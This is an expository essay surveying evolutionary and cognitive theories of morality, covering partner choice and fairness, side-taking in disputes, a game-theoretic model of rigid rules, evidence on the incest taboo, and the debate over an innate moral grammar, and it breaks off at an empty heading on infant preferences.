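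Reciprocity explains less about how much people think each person should get. If two people earn $10 together and nothing apart, both gain from splitting it $8 to $2, and repeated meetings could sustain that split for years, even though many people would call it unfair.

### Partner choice and fair division

*A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) argued that the sense of fairness evolved because people choose whom to cooperate with. In *The Origins of Fairness*, Baumard writes that people who offered less than others were left without partners, and people who offered more were exploited.

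Partner choice can lead people to share equally when they contribute equally, and in proportion to their work when they contribute different amounts. Suppose any two women who gather honey together bring home 10 pots, and each could easily find another partner. A woman who insists on keeping seven will lose her partner to someone who offers five, and a woman who keeps only three could get five elsewhere. So they settle on five each. Now suppose some women gather 10 pots each when they work with a partner, while most gather only five. Two of the better gatherers would get 10 each, so a better gatherer who works with an ordinary partner will want 10 of their 15 pots rather than half.

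André and other colleagues later extended this idea into a general theory of moral judgement, which Le Pargneux (2025) reviews in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*. A person who takes too much gains now but may lose partners later, so she must ensure that others do not regret having cooperated with her. According to the theory, moral cognition solves this problem by finding the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, where each party's gain is what she gets under the agreement minus what she would get without it. People then judge it wrong to give anyone less than this agreement would, and feel a duty to keep to it even when tempted to cheat.

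For example, suppose two people can earn 12 together and nothing apart. If one gets *x*, the product of their gains is *x*(12 − *x*), which is greatest when *x* is 6. But if one of them could have earned 4 alone, and *x* is her share, the product is (*x* − 4)(12 − *x*), which is greatest when *x* is 8. Her partner then gets 4, so each gains 4 from working together.

The second case fits common ideas of fairness less well. If the partner is destitute and has nothing to fall back on, his fair share under the theory is half that of a woman who could have managed without him. Some people would think his need gives him a claim to more. They might be wrong about what is fair, but the theory is meant to explain what people think.

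Le Pargneux reports that André and colleagues use the same logic to explain property, duties to kin, the prohibition of violence, punishment and obedience to authority. The trolley cases are a problem for this logic because the person who dies gains nothing from the sacrifice in either Switch or Footbridge. If everyone had agreed on a rule before knowing which position they would be in, they might well have chosen to save the five in both cases. Neither way of applying the theory explains why people accept the sacrifice more readily in Switch.

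Cosmides and colleagues doubt that one system produces all moral intuitions, because behavior that helped our ancestors reproduce in one kind of relationship would have harmed them in another. Killing a member of one's own band commonly brings shame and anger, while killing a rival from another group commonly brings pride and praise. They expect the mind to contain separate systems for kin, friends, mates, enemies and so on, each producing different intuitions about how people ought to behave. If they are right, partner choice may explain fairness between people who could work with someone else, but it is less likely to explain everything people call moral.

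*The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) uses two-player games to examine whether several moral concerns could survive together. It represents each of the five moral foundations as a change to a game's payoffs. Someone who cares about fairness, for example, gets extra satisfaction when both players do about equally well. A concern is stable if people who have it reproduce at least as successfully as everyone else, even when a few people with a different concern join the population. In every game, at least two of the foundations were stable, so people with different moral outlooks could coexist. But two foundations were enough to produce every stable pattern of behaviour, so the model gives little reason to think that natural selection produced all five separately.

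### Taking sides in disputes

Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban start with people who are watching a quarrel and have to decide whom to support. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* summarises their account, in which everyone has in mind a set of moral wrongs, some more serious than others. When a dispute begins, bystanders side against whoever has done the more serious wrong. By punishing the wrongdoer, they show others which side they are on.

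Suppose two men in a village fight over a goat. If all the villagers support their own friends, the village may split evenly and the quarrel may become a feud. If they all support the stronger man, the quarrel ends quickly, but he can take whatever he likes next time. If they all side against the man who stole the goat, the quarrel also ends quickly, and neither man can count on their support in advance.

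This would explain why people pay so much attention to what someone did rather than how things turned out. Witnesses in Footbridge can easily agree that one man pushed another, but they may argue about whether the five would have died anyway. It would also explain why people condemn acts that hurt nobody, because a rule can help bystanders choose the same side as long as they all know it. But flipping a switch is an act too, so the account explains the difference between Switch and Footbridge only if people already regard pushing as the more serious wrong.

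If almost any shared rule would do, it is also unclear why rules against killing and theft are so common. DeScioli and Kurzban answer that people try to promote rules that suit them. Nearly everyone benefits from a ban on killing, and would choose it without knowing their place in society. Other rules spread because they give some group an advantage, and these differ from place to place. This is reasonable, but it means that competition over rules explains most of the content of morality, while taking sides explains why people need rules at all. And people could compete over rules by persuading and pressuring one another, without any genetic change.

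### A model of rigid rules

These accounts do little to explain why people often treat moral rules as allowing no exceptions. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty of checking excuses. In its example, two roommates, Alice and Bob, each clean when they think it is their turn. If Alice says she has too much work, Bob cannot tell whether she is overwhelmed or lazy. If Alice must clean every Sunday, there is nothing to argue about when she doesn't, but she has to clean even when she is ill.

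In their model, a person first decides whether to contribute to something that benefits the group. Contributing costs her γ in normal conditions and a larger amount, γH, in hardship, such as illness. Others can see whether she contributed but cannot reliably see why. If she shirks in normal conditions, others mistake her for someone in hardship with probability ε.

She then meets a series of new people, who use her reputation to decide whether to trust her. Anyone who trusts her loses *c*, and she gains *b*. She can then repay the trust, losing *c* herself and giving the other person *b*, or cheat by keeping what she was given. If she cheats, nobody trusts her again, because she could restore her reputation only by repaying someone's trust, and nobody gives her the chance.

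People also differ in patience, δ, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone with a patience of 0.25 values a benefit in the next round a quarter as much as the same benefit now. More patient people have more to gain from a good reputation, so contributing can be a sign that someone will repay trust.

People following a flexible rule trust contributors and anyone who seems to have faced hardship, while people following a rigid rule trust only contributors. The table shows how patient someone must be to cooperate when *c* = 1, *b* = 2, γ = 0.5, γH = 2 and ε = 0.4.

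| Decision | Formula | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute in normal conditions, rigid rule | γ/*b* | 0.25 |
| Contribute in normal conditions, flexible rule | γ/((1 − ε)*b*) | about 0.42 |
| Repay trust, either rule | *c*/*b* | 0.5 |
| Contribute in hardship, rigid rule | γH/(γH + *b* − *c*) | about 0.67 |

Under the rigid rule, contributing lowers her payoff by 0.5 now but makes the next person trust her, which is worth 2. She contributes if her patience, the fraction of its full value she gives a future benefit, is at least 0.25. Under the flexible rule, she would get away with shirking 40 per cent of the time, so contributing gains her less and the threshold rises to 0.42. People with a patience between 0.25 and 0.42 are opportunists who contribute only when excuses don't work.

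Contributing in hardship lowers a person's payoff by 2. In return, a person who repays trust gains *b* − *c*, or 1, in every later round. Only someone with a patience of about 0.67 or more values those gains at 2 or more. Under the flexible rule, nobody contributes in hardship, because there is no penalty for refusing.

To see why people might refuse to accept excuses, imagine 300 people whose patience is spread evenly between 0 and 1, of whom one in five faces hardship. Under the flexible rule, 60 people have a genuine excuse. Another 100 shirk in normal conditions, and 40 of them pass for people in hardship. So 100 people appear to have an excuse, but only 30 of them are patient enough to repay trust. Trusting someone means giving up 1 unit and getting 2 back if she repays, so it is worthwhile only if at least half of those trusted repay. Nobody therefore has a reason to trust people with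 an excuse, and the flexible rule breaks down.

Under the rigid rule, 200 of the 300 people contribute, including 20 in hardship. Of these 200, 140 will repay trust, so it makes sense to trust contributors. Of the 64 people who do not contribute but have an apparent excuse, only 10 would repay trust, so it makes sense for everyone to turn all 64 away, even though those 10 have a genuine excuse.

The rigid rule also makes some people contribute when contributing does more harm than good. In the example Lie-Panis and colleagues graph, a contribution is worth 0.75 to the group, so someone who contributes in hardship loses 2 to give others 0.75. They describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. Only the flexible rule is stable when people are patient and excuses are hard to fake, but if people are less patient or excuses are easier to fake, sometimes only the rigid rule works.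 If people are extremely impatient, cooperation breaks down under either rule.

This may help explain why duties feel non-negotiable. When a rule is rigid, a good reason for breaking it does nothing to restore other people's trust. Someone who broke a promise because she was ill may likewise feel that her illness doesn't fully excuse her. Lie-Panis and colleagues suggest that people may treat some rules as absolute because they sense that following them strictly is the most reliable way to sustain cooperation.

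But the people in the model do not feel bound by anything. They weigh gains and losses at every step, and someone with a patience of 0.6 breaks the rigid rule as soon as she faces hardship. The model is therefore better at explaining why other people refuse to accept her excuse than why she would refuse to make one. O'Connor raises this problem for evolutionary models in general, which show what behaviour selection would favour but not which psychological trait produces it. People could keep a rigid rule because they feel an absolute duty or because they fear losing friends.

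Avataneo and colleagues studied people who do ignore the costs. In this condition, which they call moral overdrive, moral concerns completely outweigh reproductive success in a person's decisions. They found that moral overdrive can be stable in some games but never makes the population better off than it would be without the moral concern. This does not contradict the model of rigid rules, in which people always take costs into account, but it is a reason not to assume that an absolute sense of duty must have benefited the group.

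A rigid rule can also be stable without doing any good. None of the conditions for stability include how much a contribution benefits the group, and Lie-Panis and colleagues point out that their results would still hold if the benefit were zero. Keeping the rule only has to be a good enough sign that someone will repay trust. A community could use a burdensome and pointless display of loyalty in the same way.

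The model shows how rigid rules can be stable, but not whether genes or culture produced them. Lie-Panis and colleagues looked for situations in which nobody could do better by behaving differently, and left how a population would reach such a situation to future work. Natural selection might have made people suspicious of excuses, or a village might have tried a flexible rule, seen people abuse it, and taught its children a stricter one.

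Their predictions fit either history. They expect people to make fewer allowances for fatigue than for visible injuries, and to apply stricter rules to strangers than to friends. They also expect stricter rules in societies where danger or scarcity makes people less able to plan for the future. They cite existing research to support some of these predictions but collected no new data.

### Three meanings of "morality evolved"

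The claim that morality evolved may mean that some components of moral psychology evolved, that the capacity to follow norms evolved, or that the capacity for distinctively moral judgement evolved. The philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon distinguish these claims in a 2010 chapter, *Evolution of Morality*, and conclude that the evidence supports the claims about components and norms relatively well but does not support the claim about moral judgement, which is the one of real interest to philosophers.

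The claim about components requires evidence that a particular emotion or tendency, such as sympathy, is a product of evolution. The case is stronger if other primates have a similar trait and if it appears early in childhood. O'Connor, drawing on a survey by the philosopher Richard Joyce, reports that other primates show distress at the suffering of others and that young children show strong empathy. She adds that sociopaths can reason and learn well but often fail to behave morally because of emotional deficits. This is evidence that moral behaviour needs more than general intelligence, but it does not show that selection favoured those emotions for their moral effects.

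Showing that norm-following evolved by natural selection would require evidence that people in every society have rules about what others must do, that children learn these rules more readily than general learning would allow, and that people follow them even when nobody is there to punish them. An evolved capacity to follow norms would apply to rules about table manners as much as to rules about murder, so it would not explain the content of moral rules. Cultural evolution may have produced some of the psychology of norms.

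Distinctively moral judgement is harder to trace to natural selection. One would have to show that people everywhere treat moral rules as a separate kind of rule, and that this way of thinking spread because it helped their ancestors to reproduce. O'Connor mentions a study by Nucci in which Amish schoolchildren made this kind of distinction. They said it would be all right to work on Sunday if God allowed it, but most did not say the same about stealing. However, the cross-cultural studies of where people draw the line between moral and other rules, and of how far they apply their rules to distant places, make it doubtful that everyone draws it in the same way.

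Researchers have also proposed advantages that moral judgement could have given people. Joyce thinks that judging an act to be wrong strengthened people's resolve to cooperate. The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks that treating moral rules as binding on everyone helped people to coordinate. Identifying a possible advantage is not by itself evidence that moral judgement evolved because of it.

Kin selection and reciprocity mainly support the claim about components of morality, such as affection for relatives and anger at cheats. André and colleagues, and DeScioli and Kurzban, try to explain moral judgement itself, so they need the most demanding kind of evidence. O'Connor is less concerned with this distinction, and thinks scientists can explain the evolution of guilt or empathy without deciding which traits are truly moral.

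### Testing whether a moral trait is an adaptation

To show that a moral intuition is an adaptation, researchers have to show that it would have helped ancestral people to reproduce, that it develops reliably in ordinary conditions, and that its details suit the problem it supposedly solved. They also have to rule out that it is a by-product of something more general, such as intelligence. Finding the intuition in every society is not enough, because people could have learned it from one another, as they could have learned to cook.

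Critics charge that many evolutionary accounts of human psychology are untested stories. For example, evolutionary psychologists might explain generosity to strangers as a habit left over from life in small bands, where nearly everyone met again, and meanness to strangers as a defence against cheats. If they can explain either behaviour after the fact, observing one of them is little evidence that the explanation is true. O'Connor notes that direct evidence about how our ancestors behaved is sparse, and that researchers may fill the gaps with their own culture's beliefs and biases.

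Cosmides and colleagues reply that a hypothesis about what a trait is for also predicts how it should work, and that researchers can test those predictions on living people. Their example is food sharing. When hunting depends mostly on luck, everyone benefits from pooling the catch, since a hunter who finds nothing today may feed the others tomorrow. When success depends on effort, pooling rewards people who don't try. If selection shaped intuitions about sharing, people should notice whether bad luck or laziness left someone in need, and think it fairer to share with the unlucky. Such a system might also respond when someone fails too many times in a row for bad luck to explain it.

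The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a similar argument about cheating. Cosmides and Tooby used the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. People often choose the wrong cards when the rule links arbitrary letters and numbers. They do much better when it says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet some requirement, such as being old enough to drink beer. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that the mind has a specialised way of detecting cheats. But people might also be better at reasoning about permissions in general, which would support an evolved capacity for norms, or they might have had more practice with such rules.

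O'Connor's discussion of guilt shows how evidence can count against an evolutionary hypothesis. People who feel guilty often apologise, make amends and even punish themselves, all of which involve some sacrifice. The economist Robert Frank proposed that moral emotions evolved as hard-to-fake signals. If guilt evolved for that purpose, others should be able to recognise it easily. But unlike anger or fear, guilt has no typical facial expression or posture, so signalling is unlikely to be its whole function.

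Another hypothesis fits the evidence better. In repeated games, two people who return like for like can get stuck punishing each other after a single mistake, and an apology can restore cooperation. Apologies that required little sacrifice would be easy to abuse, but one that requires a large sacrifice is worthwhile only for someone who intends to cooperate for a long time afterwards. This would explain why guilt leads people to make sacrifices. Rosenstock and O'Connor also found that if expressions of guilt are even slightly trustworthy, apologies can require less sacrifice and guilt is more likely to evolve.

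Examples like these count against the charge that evolutionary hypotheses are untestable, because researchers checked the hypotheses against evidence that could have contradicted them. But the examples do not show whether the traits are genetic. A child who grows up in a band that shares food could learn to ask whether someone is unlucky or lazy, and a child who has been caught lying could learn that an apology works better if it involves some sacrifice. O'Connor thinks that researchers have to separate the effects of genes, culture and learning case by case. A trait may also have begun as a learned behaviour, since selection can favour people who learn a useful behaviour more easily, until the behaviour needs very little learning.

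To separate these influences, researchers need cases in which an evolved mechanism and a learned rule would produce different judgements. Incest is a promising case because the people someone grows up with are not always the relatives their community forbids them to marry.

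## The incest taboo as a test case

In *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, Cofnas (2020) reports that many scholars regard the taboo on sex between brothers and sisters as the best example of a moral norm with an evolutionary explanation, though he thinks the explanation fails. It dates to 1891, when the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people have an innate aversion to sex with anyone they have lived very closely with since early childhood. In most families those people are brothers and sisters, so the aversion would prevent inbreeding even if nobody knew that inbreeding was dangerous.

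The danger of inbreeding comes from gene variants that do damage only when a child inherits a copy from each parent. If a man has one copy of such a variant, his sister has about a one in two chance of having it too, and a child of two carriers has a one in four chance of getting both copies. A child of the brother and sister would therefore run a risk of about one in eight from that variant alone. An unrelated woman is much less likely to carry the same rare variant.

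Westermarck also claimed that this aversion leads people to disapprove of incest by others, and that their disapproval becomes custom and law. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, call his claim about childhood the aversion hypothesis and his claim about disapproval the expression hypothesis. The aversion hypothesis could be true even if the expression hypothesis is false, and most of the evidence concerns aversion.

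### Unrelated children who grew up together

Siblings usually grow up together, but they also hear that they must not marry each other. To separate the two influences, researchers looked for unrelated children who had grown up together.

The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found such children in northern Taiwan, where parents arranged two kinds of marriage. In a "major" marriage, the couple first met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage, the groom's parents had adopted the bride as a young girl and brought her up with him. Wolf examined more than 14,000 marriages. Minor marriages ended in divorce 2.5 times as often as major ones, which produced 25 per cent more children. Minor marriages did worst when the bride had joined the family before she was three.

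Critics suggested other reasons for this. Adoption may have traumatised the girls, or they may have resented a boy whom his parents treated better. Minor marriages also brought less ceremony and status. Wolf considered and rejected such explanations, and one of his results supports him. He found no sign of sexual dissatisfaction when the groom was at least nine years older, although adoption was presumably just as hard on those girls. But minor marriages produced more than four children on average, so growing up together can hardly have ended desire.

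The other well-known evidence comes from kibbutzim, the collective farms of Israel. Until the 1980s, most kibbutzim brought up children from birth in groups of about 15, and the children saw their parents for only a few hours a day. Joseph Shepher studied 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 of the couples, or 0.5 per cent, came from the same group, when he would have expected about 4 per cent by chance. None of the 14 had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher attributed this to aversion because, he said, no rule forbade such marriages and parents would have welcomed them.

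Shor and Simchai doubt that marriage patterns measure aversion, and they doubt the claim that no rule existed. Most of these young people went into the army after school and met other partners there, so they may have married outsiders without feeling any aversion to their peers. Earlier observers had also reported that kibbutzim disapproved of sex within the group. Shor and Simchai therefore interviewed 60 people who had grown up in 22 kibbutzim. A third remembered strong attraction to at least one peer, and a fifth remembered moderate attraction. 43 per cent had been indifferent, and only two people described aversion.

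Even so, only three of those who had felt attracted went on to have full consensual intercourse with a peer. Some feared rejection by someone they would have to go on living with. Others sensed disapproval, and one woman recalled that people who heard about her boyfriend asked whether it was incest. Shor and Simchai argue that members of a small, close-knit group suppress their attraction to one another because a couple could damage the group. In their interviews, people from less cohesive groups were far more likely to report attraction.

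These interviews are good evidence against a general aversion, but weaker evidence against the idea that growing up together reduces attraction. Anyone who had been drawn to even one peer counted as attracted, and the average interviewee had about six peers of the opposite sex. Nobody measured how many of six outsiders the same person would have liked. The result about cohesion is also ambiguous, because Westermarck's view also implies that the children who felt most like siblings should have been the least attracted to each other. Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell criticised the study, and Shor and Simchai renewed their challenge to Westermarck in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012).

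A defender of Westermarck could reply that indifference prevents inbreeding almost as well as disgust does. That may be enough to support the aversion hypothesis, but it weakens the expression hypothesis, because indifference seems less likely than disgust to lead people to condemn incest.

### Years of living together

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, directly tested whether growing up with a sibling is linked to condemning sibling incest. They asked 186 Californian students to rank 19 acts from least to most wrong, including smoking dope, a man killing his wife, and sex and marriage between a brother and sister. Among the 112 students who had a sibling of the opposite sex, those who had lived with such siblings for more years before age 18 tended to rank sibling incest as worse. The correlation was 0.29 overall, 0.40 for men with sisters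 and 0.23 for women with brothers.

Years spent with a sibling of the same sex did not predict condemnation (the correlation was 0.01). They should have if the pattern arose because stable or traditional families keep siblings together for longer and also teach stricter morals. Knowing who was a blood relative did not seem to matter either. Among the thirteen students who had only step- or adoptive siblings of the opposite sex, the correlation between years together and condemnation was 0.61, though 13 people are too few to give a reliable figure.

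In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed that the mind estimates kinship from two cues. A child who sees her mother caring for a newborn has strong evidence that the baby is her sibling. A younger child cannot have seen this with an older sibling, so he has to rely on how long they live together. Studies of more than 600 people matched this prediction. Among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, those who had lived with the sibling for longer helped the sibling more, felt more disgust at the thought of sex with the sibling, and judged incest between other people more harshly. Among those who had seen it, the number of years made no difference.

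We would not expect this pattern if people had only a general tendency to absorb the surrounding culture. But the results on moral judgement came from small groups, one of 47 people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling and one of 30 older siblings. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, which also used a small sample, found that years with a same-sex sibling predicted moral judgement but years with an opposite-sex sibling did not, the reverse of the 2003 result. Researchers also disagree about timing. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total number of years mattered more than the age at which two children began to live together, while *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) found support for a sensitive period in early childhood.

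Even if the 2003 correlation is sound, it accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how students ranked sibling incest. Students who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings still ranked it about halfway up the list, averaging 9.4 compared with 11.5 for the rest. So something other than years of living together must explain most of the condemnation. Lieberman and colleagues found that parents' attitudes to sex had no independent effect, but they asked about sexual behaviour in general. And if nearly all the parents condemned incest, their influence would not show up as a difference between students.

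### From "I do not want to" to "no one may"

A man who feels no desire for his sister has no obvious reason to care what other brothers and sisters do. Wolf called this the moralization problem. He might even find incest between others disgusting without condemning it, just as people find eating pig brains disgusting without condemning it. A strong desire can even lead to a rule against acting on it. Cofnas points out that many societies restrict nepotism because people want to favour their relatives.

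The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a related difficulty, the representation problem. The aversion is to people one grew up with, but the taboo is on siblings, including a brother and sister who first meet at 30 and excluding unrelated children who shared a nursery. Neven Sesardic replied that people do not know what causes their aversion, so they explain it by the most natural category available, "sister" or "brother". Cofnas objects that this assumes siblings were already an important category. The objection is not decisive, since births are hard to miss and early humans could easily have noticed which children had the same mother.

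Westermarck himself answered the moralization problem by proposing that aversions many people share readily become moral disapproval. Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often". When the word appeared in a story about a student choosing discussion topics, people judged the student more harshly. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating rose only from 2.7 to 14, which is still close to "not at all wrong". In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz cites the same experiment as evidence that moral judgements depend on emotion. But he also thinks a pang of disgust is not enough for a moral attitude, which requires a tendency to blame others for an act and to feel guilt or shame at doing it oneself.

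In 2012, Lieberman and Lobel returned to the question with another kibbutz study. Cofnas reports that in one survey, people who had lived with their peers for longer were no more likely to think sex between two members of a group was wrong. In a second survey, people ranked ten acts, with 1 as the most wrong. Those who had spent more years with their peers ranked sex between peers as worse, with a correlation of 0.34, and their own aversion accounted for the link. Cofnas calls this effect very small, but it is slightly larger than the main correlation in the 2003 study. His better point is that sex between peers had an average rank of 8.9, less wrong than speeding at 6.7, while sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.8. Personal aversion may make people a little stricter, but it did not produce anything close to the incest taboo among people who had spent their childhood together.

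People may have a more direct evolutionary reason to object to other people's incest. If a woman's brother and sister have a sick child, she loses a healthy niece or nephew and may have to help care for the sick one. Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012), in *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, therefore expected people to oppose inbreeding in proportion to the harm it would do to them and their relatives, whether or not they took part. In *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, people's choices between pairs of inbreeding scenarios fitted such predictions about equally well whether or not they imagined themselves involved, but the results could not show whether cultural norms were responsible.

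This would explain why people want to stop incest within their own family. It is a weaker explanation of why they condemn it between strangers, whose children do them no harm. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that in the small groups where humans evolved, most of the people anyone could influence were relatives, so there was little need to make an exception for strangers. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it is true.

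### Marriage alliances and forbidden cousins

Anthropologists such as Edward Tylor and Claude Lévi-Strauss explained the taboo as a cultural rule that helps families form alliances through marriage. Marrying a neighbour's daughter gives two families a reason to help each other, while marrying a sister brings no new in-laws. Lévi-Strauss thought that human society began with this rule. Cofnas replies that some societies have existed without it. Brother-sister marriage was common among ordinary people in Roman Egypt for at least two and a half centuries, and Zoroastrian authorities encouraged it for much longer. A need for allies also explains a ban on marriage better than a ban on sex, since a secret affair between siblings need not stop either of them from marrying into another family.

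Both theories have difficulty explaining the rules about cousins. Many societies accept or encourage marriage between first cousins, and others forbid it. In a Lebanese village that Justine McCabe studied in the 1970s, custom favoured marriage between a man and his father's brother's daughter. The two had often grown up almost like brother and sister. Such marriages produced 23 per cent fewer children than others and ended in divorce four times as often, which is what the aversion hypothesis predicts. But the custom encouraged matches that the expression hypothesis predicts people would forbid. It also kept marriages within the father's family, which is a poor way to gain outside allies. Relatedness cannot explain the preference either, because a man's other first cousins are normally just as closely related to him.

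In the West, the ban on cousin marriage comes largely from the Church. In the late sixth century, Pope Gregory I defended it by saying that the children of such marriages did not thrive. The anthropologist Jack Goody suspected another motive, since people with fewer permitted spouses were more likely to die without heirs and leave their property to the Church. Either way, many Westerners are now repelled by the idea of marrying a cousin without knowing where the rule came from.

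Gregory's argument supports a third explanation, that people noticed incest produced sick children and made a rule against it. Cofnas prefers this explanation for the sibling taboo as well. William Durham found this belief about sick children in 20 of the 60 cultures whose records he examined. He also found that small populations whose members marry among themselves tend to have taboos that cover fewer relatives. Inbreeding is less dangerous in these populations because many harmful variants have already died out. People may have adjusted their rules to the danger, or groups whose rules suited their circumstances may have done better. This explanation avoids the moralization problem, because a sick child can be a burden on the whole community. But Durham found the belief in only a minority of cultures, and people who already had a taboo may have invented the belief to justify it.

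### Julie and Mark again

In Haidt's story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once, using two kinds of contraception, and keep it secret. These details remove nearly everything that would make the taboo useful according to any of these theories. No sick child will be born, both siblings can still marry into other families, and the experience brings them closer instead of dividing the family. Most people still think it was wrong.

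If Westermarck was right, we would expect the judgement to survive Haidt's precautions. The aversion he described depends on a shared childhood, so contraception would not remove it, just as knowing that a stepsister is unrelated does not seem to. A cultural rule can also outlive its purpose, as the rule about cousins may have done. The judgement's survival is therefore not evidence that people have detected some hidden harm in the story.

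People who struggle to defend their judgment may still have a reason for it. Cofnas notes that when Royzman and colleagues asked people why incest is wrong, many said that it is wrong in principle, whatever the consequences. Someone who believes this is not dumbfounded when Haidt removes the consequences, though she still has to explain why the principle is true. Others might say that Julie and Mark were wrong to risk their relationship because they could not have known beforehand that the night would do no harm, just as a drunk driver is wrong to set out even if he gets home safely. But two old friends who sleep together take a similar risk with their friendship, and few people would condemn them nearly as strongly.

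## Whether children are born with moral principles or learn them

A person's feelings about incest may depend partly on whom she grew up with. It is harder to think of an experience that would teach a child that a man may send a boxcar towards one person but may not push someone in front of it. Parents rarely bring up such cases, yet most people answer straight away when they hear about Switch and Footbridge. In Hauser and colleagues' internet study, most people who judged two such cases differently could not give a reason that explained the difference. Hauser and others concluded that children are born with the principles behind these verdicts, much as the linguist Noam Chomsky thinks they are born with principles of grammar.

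### The argument for an inborn moral grammar

Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus concerns rules that children follow without having heard enough to learn them. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who always moved the first "is" would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hardly ever make this mistake. Chomsky thought they hear too few questions formed from such sentences to have learned to avoid it, so they must be born expecting grammar to depend on how a sentence is built.

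In 1971, the political philosopher John Rawls compared the sense of justice to knowledge of grammar. Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman took up the comparison in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, asking whether people are aware of the principles they use and whether all humans share them. John Mikhail proposed a detailed account of what the principles might be. In his account, the mind first infers from a description who did what to whom, what the person's aim was, and which effects were means to it and which were side effects. It then applies rules to the result. One rule forbids battery, which is harmful contact without consent. Another, the principle of double effect, permits some harms that are side effects of achieving a greater good, but not harms that are means to it. Together, these rules allow the man to flip the switch but not to push.

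The argument that such rules are inborn starts from children's judgments. Powell, Derbyshire and Guttentag (2012), in *Biases in Children's and Adults' Moral Judgments*, found that five- and six-year-olds already thought harm was worse when someone caused it by acting rather than by failing to act, and when it was a means rather than a side effect. But they also thought harm was worse when it involved physical contact with the victim, so a child who objects to pushing in Footbridge may be objecting to the contact rather than to the use of a person as a means.

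The next step in the argument is that nobody teaches children these distinctions. This is true of explicit teaching, since few parents could state the principle of double effect. But children might pick up a principle from how adults react to particular cases, just as they learn what "dog" means without a definition. To conclude that the distinctions are inborn, one has to show that children could not have inferred them from such evidence, and most of the disagreement is about whether they could have.

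If the principles were completely fixed, societies should agree more than they do. Dwyer (2006) suggests that inborn principles have settings that a child's surroundings determine, so each child ends up with her own version of morality. Linguists have proposed the same for grammar. English puts words like "in" before the noun and Japanese puts them after it, and on this view a child only has to learn which order her language uses. An inborn moral principle might likewise forbid harming members of one's group and leave the child to learn who belongs to it.

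### Prinz's objections

Prinz counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to that trait. An innate trait can still be learned, as when a starling learns its songs by imitation, using an inborn capacity that evolved for learning songs. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to play toy pianos. Pigeons have no inborn capacity for that, and they learned it through rewards, as they could have learned many other tricks. Prinz thinks children acquire morality more the way the pigeons learned the piano, with the help of emotions that evolved for other purposes.

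Prinz doubts that an inborn rule that each culture adjusts would explain much. If the rule is "do not harm others, except when...", and each culture fills in the exceptions, the exceptions may account for most of what people judge right or wrong. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from another village. Prinz argues that a rule with no limit on its exceptions is empty, because "do not do it except when it is all right" is compatible with any act. The objection has less force against Mikhail's principles, which concern how a harm comes about. A headhunter might still think it worse to kill a fellow villager as a means to an end than as a side effect.

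Prinz agrees that an argument from the poverty of the stimulus would be powerful if it worked. He answers Dwyer's 1999 version, which concerns the distinction between moral rules and conventions. Children begin to draw this distinction between the ages of two and three, although nobody explains it to them. Prinz replies that adults reveal it in how they discipline children. Parents tend to respond to a moral wrong by asserting their power and talking about rights, and to a breach of convention by giving reasons and talking about social order. Researchers have observed this among parents of three-year-olds, and in Japan and India as well as in the West. Children also learn from other children, who may laugh at a boy who wears pyjamas to school but will be furious with one who starts fights.

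A child still has to generalize from the few wrongs she has been punished for to the many she has never committed, such as embezzlement and murder. Prinz thinks that "don't hurt people" is easy enough to extend to new cases. He predicts that children will be bad at guessing what adults think about sex and rank, where familiar cases are a poorer guide, and he challenges his opponents to name an inference that children make despite too little instruction. The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect looks like a candidate. His point about discipline does not easily extend to it, because parents have no obvious way of scolding reserved for harm as a means.

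A child who grew up without moral teaching would provide more direct evidence, but the one case Prinz discusses is hard to interpret. In 1799, a boy of about twelve came out of a forest in France, where he had apparently lived alone. Jean-Marc Itard, the doctor who took charge of him, named him Victor and later tested his sense of justice by punishing him after he had done his lessons well. Victor normally submitted to punishment, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard took this as proof that the boy could feel injustice. But Itard had already spent a long time punishing him for stealing, so Victor could have learned what punishment was for. Or he may have been angry only because he expected praise. Prinz points out that even rats can react violently when punishment replaces a reward they expected.

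Moral development also does not seem to follow an inborn timetable. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral reasoning, from fear of punishment to universal principles. Prinz reports that people skip stages and go back to earlier ones, that those with more schooling reach higher stages, and that people in small village societies reason only at the third stage. Puberty and language development do not vary in these ways. But Kohlberg studied how people justify their judgements, and someone could have inborn principles without being able to put them into words. The argument for a moral grammar depends on that possibility.

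### What infants prefer

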